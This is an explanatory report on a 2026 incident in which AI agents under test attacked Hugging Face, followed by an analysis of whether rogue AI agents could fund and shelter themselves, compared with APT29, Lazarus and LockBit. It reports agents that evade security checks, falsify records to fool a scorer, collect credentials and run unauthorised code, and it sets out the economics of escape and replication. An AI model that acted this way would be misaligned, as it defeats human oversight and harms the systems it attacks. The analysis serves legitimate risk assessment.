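Its agents did have a common purpose that outlasted individual members. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer one, which then directed hundreds of others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might help the group. But METR traced most of this work back to ExploitGym. Of the 100 agents it examined that joined the attack at its busiest, 97 were interested in the scorer, while 66 also had a broader interest in credentials or shared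 infrastructure.

Those figures are rough. METR had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

The agents put a lot of effort into concealment, nearly all of it meant to fool automated systems. They often reasoned about how to evade security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the test's scorer. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in this, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify small parts of the records. Unlike a spy in the same position, who would worry most about the human investigators, the agents rarely thought about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were a few harmful changes to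 Hugging Face's systems that agents had described in harmless-sounding terms.

Resources were the agents' greatest weakness. They had taken over a cloud customer's rented machine and someone else's storage account, much as a hacking group uses other people's relays and servers, but the models still ran on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Claude Mythos 5 also lacked resources when it needed a phone number to open an account. It tried several ways to get the money for one, failed, and used a free email service instead.

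### How the agents came back

Recovery is the hardest test to judge. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, the ones METR quotes did not resist. One thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the message board that its credential no longer worked. APT29's operators, by contrast, spent 24 hours trying to get back into the State Department's network. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agents had already lost their coordinators.

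Inside OpenAI, agents did come back. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day new agents had a new message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

A human group recovers because its members remember what they were doing. The agents that built the new board could not read the old messages, but OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when earlier agents were using such boards. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the habit, so wiping the board removed the agents' notes but left the tendency to make another board in the model's weights. A defender who cleans up the machines and restarts the same model may see the same behaviour again.

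OpenAI ended it by withdrawing the model. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Although OpenAI had full control of its own computers, it had missed another version, which it found still running six days later and shut down too.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but probably could not keep it going against an active investigation. The July attack involved far more agents than a small operation would, though OpenAI had started all of them. It still ended soon after OpenAI began to investigate seriously.

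### Doing too much and wanting to persist

An agent that takes an assigned task too far has no reason to continue once it has the answer or has used up its budget. Its developer can remove the motive for going too far by repairing an impossible task or by rewarding agents for admitting that they are stuck. An agent that wanted to persist would treat its own shutdown as the obstacle, so it would have reason to hide from people, copy its weights elsewhere and prepare in advance for being discovered. The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face during the attack, but it greatly affects how such an attack ends.

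The strongest evidence that the July agents did not want to persist is how readily some of them gave up their own runs. Several volunteered for experiments that might crash them for good, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One that still had most of its budget left concluded "Sacrifice rational" after some pressure from the group, reasoning that its chances of passing were already close to zero.

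But willingness to sacrifice one copy is weaker evidence about how the group would behave. Soldiers risk their lives for armies that intend to survive, and a group of AI agents could likewise protect its work while treating each member as expendable. The July agents kept backups of their notes and handed over to successors, though they did so to beat a test.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and thinks today's models could already cause a loss of control. Its findings suggest how agents that overdo a task might become more like agents that want to persist. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often, and some earned rewards for it. Agents also adopted goals from one another without much suspicion. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute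 deadline, which the first agent treated as permission.

Longer assignments could have the same effect. An agent whose task lasts a year, or has no natural end, needs to keep running to do it, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown even if it cared only about the task. The July agents' budgets lasted for days at most, so the incident provides little evidence about how they would have behaved over a year.

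Some evidence points the other way. The newest of the three models in Anthropic's July report was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally has, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. That helps only while the developer controls the software around the model, since someone who stole the weights could leave the instructions out.

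## What changes for an attacker with no state protection or funding?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. An agent that escaped its developer would have to buy or steal its own compute and keep the authorities away from it. A state-backed group gets help with both, because a government can pay for its hackers' work and shield them from arrest. Some attackers have only one of these advantages and some have neither, so comparing these attackers gives an idea of how much each advantage helps.

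| Attacker | Protection | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | The Russian state | The Russian state | Kept operating despite a series of reports from 2014 onwards |
| Lazarus | The North Korean state | Theft, which also brings money to the state | Stole more after American charges and sanctions |
| LockBit, a Russian-speaking extortion gang | Russia's tolerance, which does not cover servers abroad | Ransoms | Back online within days of a police operation, but much smaller two years later |
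| Karim Baratov, who helped Russian officers hack Yahoo | None in Canada, where he lived | Fees from the officers | Arrested |
| Scattered Spider, a loose network of young English-speaking hackers | None | Theft and extortion | Repeated arrests, but others carried on |

Protection matters more than funding for avoiding arrest. Baratov went to prison even though a state was his customer, while members of Lazarus, which has to bring in money, stay free.

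State funding mostly lets a group be patient. APT29 could spend at least nine months inside SolarWinds' systems before it tried anything, because the operation didn't have to cover its costs. An extortion gang can't go without income for that long. It also has to tell its victims about the theft to get paid, and each demand may start an investigation.

### Scattered Spider

Many members of Scattered Spider are teenagers or in their early twenties and live in the United States or Britain, where the police can arrest them. Spanish police arrested one alleged member, a Scottish man called Tyler Buchanan, in June 2024. American prosecutors charged him and four other alleged members that November, and one of those four, Noah Urban, received a ten-year sentence in August 2025.

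The attacks continued. In April 2025, five months after the charges, hackers linked to the network disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer for weeks. British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 that July. In September, American prosecutors charged Thalha Jubair, a 19-year-old Londoner, alleging that he took part in about 120 intrusions whose victims paid at least $115 million.

The name Scattered Spider covers whoever joins in, so the network can continue after its members are jailed. Its survival therefore depends on a supply of new people who want to do the same thing, which a single rogue agent would not have.

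### How Lazarus earns its keep

North Korea's government protects its hackers, and the money they steal helps to fund its nuclear and missile programmes. They stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team wrote for 11 governments. The US State Department later added $400 million to the 2025 figure, bringing it above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike puts the 2025 total at $2.02 billion, 51 per cent more than the year before (Fortune, 2026).

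Most of that came from one theft in February 2025, when the hackers took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had first gotten into the laptop of a developer at a company whose platform Bybit used.

The next major theft was far larger. Around 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's thefts at $7.4 billion for 2026 up to that point and $12.8 billion since 2017, in 100 incidents. Five of those incidents brought in $9.1 billion, while the other 95 averaged about $39 million each.

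A state can tolerate income this uneven because it can fund its hackers through a bad year. An agent that had to pay for its chips every month would need either steadier income or large savings.

An attacker's savings are vulnerable too. After the Binance theft, issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) and the council overseeing one of the networks involved froze nearly $2.7 billion, about 42 per cent of the total stolen. TRM found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them. By 23 November the amount frozen, seized or returned had passed $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That left more than $3 billion, which exceeds everything North Korea stole in 2025.

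Spending the money takes a network of people. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes North Koreans abroad and foreign helpers in China, Russia, Cambodia, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere who turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. At least 15 Chinese banks have handled money from the thefts or from North Korean IT workers abroad. Friendly governments also help in other ways. For example, a Russian veto ended the United Nations panel that used to monitor the sanctions, and the monitoring team was created to replace it.

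A rogue agent would start without any of these contacts, though it might need them less. It would not need physical cash, and some sellers of compute accept cryptocurrency. North Korean officials have used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and copper. The hard part for an agent would be finding sellers who ask few questions and have enough chips.

### LockBit before and after the police operation

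LockBit is a good test of whether a gang without state funding can recover from a heavy blow. Its core team supplied the ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays) and ran a website where it threatened to publish stolen data, while partners called affiliates carried out the attacks. The core team kept 20 per cent of each ransom, according to Trend Micro, and in 2023 the gang was responsible for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks.

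SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports more than 2,500 victims and over $500 million in ransoms between 2020 and 2024. If LockBit's core team received its 20 per cent share of every ransom, it made about $100 million, or $25 million a year.

On the evening of 19 February 2024, LockBit's websites stopped responding. They returned an hour later with a notice that British police now controlled them. The National Crime Agency had infiltrated the gang's systems and taken over the one that affiliates used to build and run their attacks. The operation, called Cronos, included the FBI, Europol and ten other partners, and also captured LockBit's source code.

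The police then used LockBit's own website to expose affiliates, of whom the gang had nearly 200, and to reveal that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In May they named the gang's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian whom they could not arrest in his own country. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports, however, that police arrested one of the gang's suspected developers while he was on holiday, at the request of the French authorities.

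LockBit restored its servers almost immediately after the operation against it. DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down* describes how the gang had a new site and was naming more victims within days, but LockBit admitted that rebuilding its network of affiliates would take time. Searchlight Cyber saw a notable fall in new victims and signs that the gang was finding it harder to recruit. A year later, a researcher told Computer Weekly that affiliates had moved to other schemes or were working independently.

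| Period | LockBit's activity |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 to 33 per cent of all ransomware attacks |
| 2024 | 526 victims claimed, about ten a week |
| Two weeks in June 2026 | 26 and 33 victims claimed |
| From early August 2026 | Four to ten victims claimed a week |
| 30 days to 22 August 2026 | 18 victims claimed |

The 2024 figure comes from American Banker's *Bank ransomware threat LockBit appears to be on the decline*. It was still the highest for any gang in that count, just ahead of the 499 claimed by its rival RansomHub, but it includes the weeks before the operation. The weekly figures for 2026 are from IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026), and the 30-day count is from RansomLook's *Lockbit5*. All these counts rely on the gang's own posts, which it may exaggerate to look healthy.

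SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026) gives 749 ransomware incidents worldwide in May 2026. LockBit's 18 posts in a month would be about 2 per cent of that total, and its June pace would be about 17 per cent. These shares are rough because the sources count differently, but even the higher one is well below the gang's share in 2023.

The LockBit gang lost most of its business but is still attacking people two and a half years later, so "dismantled" is too strong a word. Its servers came back in days and its affiliates did not, so the lasting damage was probably to its relations with people. The arrests, the naming of its leader and competition from rivals all happened in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline.

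The operation did much less for victims in general. Affiliates who leave one gang can join another, and more than one new gang forms each week, according to Palmer (2026), *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report*. This makes the ransomware trade much harder to stop than any single gang. The equivalent for AI would be a steady supply of new rogue agents from different sources, which could keep the problem going even if the authorities stopped every agent they found.

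### Is a rogue agent more like a gang?

A rogue agent's finances and legal position would be closer to LockBit's than to APT29's. It would be slightly worse off than LockBit, whose leaders at least live in a country that leaves them alone.

Police can arrest a human hacker who goes on holiday abroad, but they can't arrest an AI agent. Operation Cronos did LockBit the most lasting harm through an embarrassing leak that drove affiliates to rival groups. An agent's copies would not leave for a rival after such a leak, though people it hired might.

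But a gang can pause its attacks. LockBit's leaders can live on their savings, and a teenager in Scattered Spider can stop for a year and stay with his parents. An agent has to pay for its chips for as long as it runs, and if it stops paying, it stops running. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, the 160-chip installation from the forum debate would cost about $3.5 million a year.

LockBit's core team, on $25 million a year, could have rented about seven such installations. North Korea could have rented nearly 580 with its 2025 takings. The participant who estimated the hardware thought each installation might produce up to 15,000 tokens a second, enough to run 300 agents at once if each needed 50 tokens a second.

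### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR studied these questions in a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication, and found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents. For income, it looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or a manager and asks for a payment. Agents that captured 5 per cent of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With $200 million a year, they could rent 57 of the installations described above, or about 9,000 chips.

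METR thought agents could probably get round sellers' basic identity checks through front companies. They might also buy gaming graphics processors, which METR estimated make up about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI models. If the agents spread across many hidden clusters and were good at staying anonymous, the authorities would struggle to find most of them.

The income estimate is the weakest part, because the 5 per cent is an assumption. Human fraudsters already compete for this money, and banks would respond to a sudden increase in fraud. Money from email fraud also goes into bank accounts, which a person or company must own. Criminals therefore usually depend on people who lend their accounts, and any of them can keep the money or talk to the police.

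Finding no decisive barrier also does not show that a population of rogue agents would grow. Even the commenter in the forum debate who thought rogue agents might be very difficult to eliminate did not expect them to control 5 per cent of the world's AI chips. The commenter thought their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments took more care over who received new chips.

The March 2026 study of autonomous hacking agents adds that an agent with its own chips needs people to install and look after them. One large cluster needs fewer helpers than many small ones, but its noise and electricity use make it easier to find. Having more helpers increases the risk that one will get caught, steal the chips or blackmail the agent by threatening to switch them off. The study also considers whether other AI agents would get to any poorly guarded compute first.

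METR's May 2026 doubts about unauthorised operations inside AI companies do not contradict the earlier analysis, because they concerned the models of the time running on their developers' machines. But an agent would have to succeed in operating without authorisation on its developer's machines before it could set up hidden clusters elsewhere.

### How fast would an agent have to rebuild?

A small calculation shows what survival would demand. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not predict what would happen. Count each separate installation as one copy, however many agents it runs, because one raid would stop them all. Suppose that takedowns remove a share p of the copies each month, and that the survivors earn enough to increase their number by a share r. If there are N copies at the start of the month, the number at the end is

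N × (1 − p) × (1 + r)

The population holds steady or grows only if (1 + r)(1 − p) is at least 1, which means r must be at least p / (1 − p).

| Share removed each month (p) | Growth needed from the survivors (r) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

If an agent starts with 100 copies and loses 30 per cent of its copies each month (p), the 70 that survive the first month must grow by 43 per cent to replace the 30 lost. If the survivors grow by only 20 per cent each month, the population shrinks by 16 per cent a month and about 12 copies are left after a year. If they grow by 50 per cent, there are about 180.

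Earnings limit r. One 160-chip installation costs about $292,000 a month to rent. Each surviving installation has to earn about $417,000 a month to cover its own rent and 43 per cent of another's. If the authorities froze 42 per cent of its takings, as happened after the Binance theft, it would need to earn about $720,000. These figures exclude set-up costs and anything lost in the raids. Stolen compute would lower the bill, but its owner can cut it off once someone notices.

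An agent might not have to steal all its money. Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with an online following, received $50,000 from the investor Marc Andreessen. It became a millionaire on paper after someone created a cryptocurrency token linked to it and gave it a share. Its admirers were supporting a kind of performance art, so this case is weak evidence of how much an agent could raise if the police wanted to shut it down.

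Rebuilding takes time as well as money. LockBit was back online within days because servers are easy to replace, but it could not replace its affiliates nearly as fast. An AI agent would likewise rebuild only as fast as its slowest step, which might be finding a seller with enough chips or a helper willing to install them.

The value of p depends on how well defenders can find installations and whether the owners or local police will then act. It would be higher if defenders could use one captured machine to find the others, and if AI companies, chip sellers and governments shared what they knew. It would be lower for small installations in countries with overstretched police. Both p and r would also change over time. An agent that earned more by committing more crimes would raise r, and probably p as well.

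The formula assumes steady losses, but real ones may come all at once. Suppose each month brings a 30 per cent chance that one discovery exposes every copy. The average loss is still 30 per cent a month, but the chance of lasting a year is 0.7¹², or about 1.4 per cent, however fast the agent rebuilds in the good months. Operation Cronos did so much damage because all the affiliates relied on one system, which the police had infiltrated. Copies that share the same weights and habits might have a similar common weakness.

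### Could a state shelter an agent?

A single installation that nobody could raid would change this calculation, because the agent could always rebuild from there. The March 2026 study considers two kinds of government that might provide one, though it calls such scenarios highly speculative.

Weak states are more likely hosts, because an agent could pay for a secure base where officials are corrupt and the government controls little of its territory. The study's model is the scam centres of Myanmar, which earn millions of dollars, and possibly billions, for the militias that leave them alone in return. If a local commander could provide enough protection, an agent would not need a deal with the national government. It might even gain power over its hosts as they came to depend on its money. Its base would need far less than a scam centre that houses thousands of workers, since 20 servers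 of the kind described above draw roughly 200 kilowatts.

A stronger state hostile to the West could offer more, including armed forces to deter a raid and help with buying equipment. In return, it might want the agent to spy for it. According to the study, most such states would probably decline, because the agent might prove unreliable or turn on them, and because other countries might threaten whoever sheltered it. The study makes a partial exception for North Korea, which already gets some of its income from hacking and has less to lose.

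The study gives three reasons to doubt that an agent could arrange any of this. Persuading officials and playing rival governments off against each other takes diplomatic skill, which an agent could lack even if it hacked as well as a professional gang. Governments would be extremely wary of an AI system that approached them on its own behalf. If the agent instead posed as a human gang looking for a remote place to put its computers, it would have to keep up the pretence with people who could visit the building.

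The remaining difficulty is that a major power might prefer to take over the agent by technical means rather than bargain with it, and the host would be in an even better position to do so. Russia can pressure LockBit's leaders but can't copy them, whereas a government or militia that houses an agent's servers can copy its weights and may then see no reason to keep honouring the deal.
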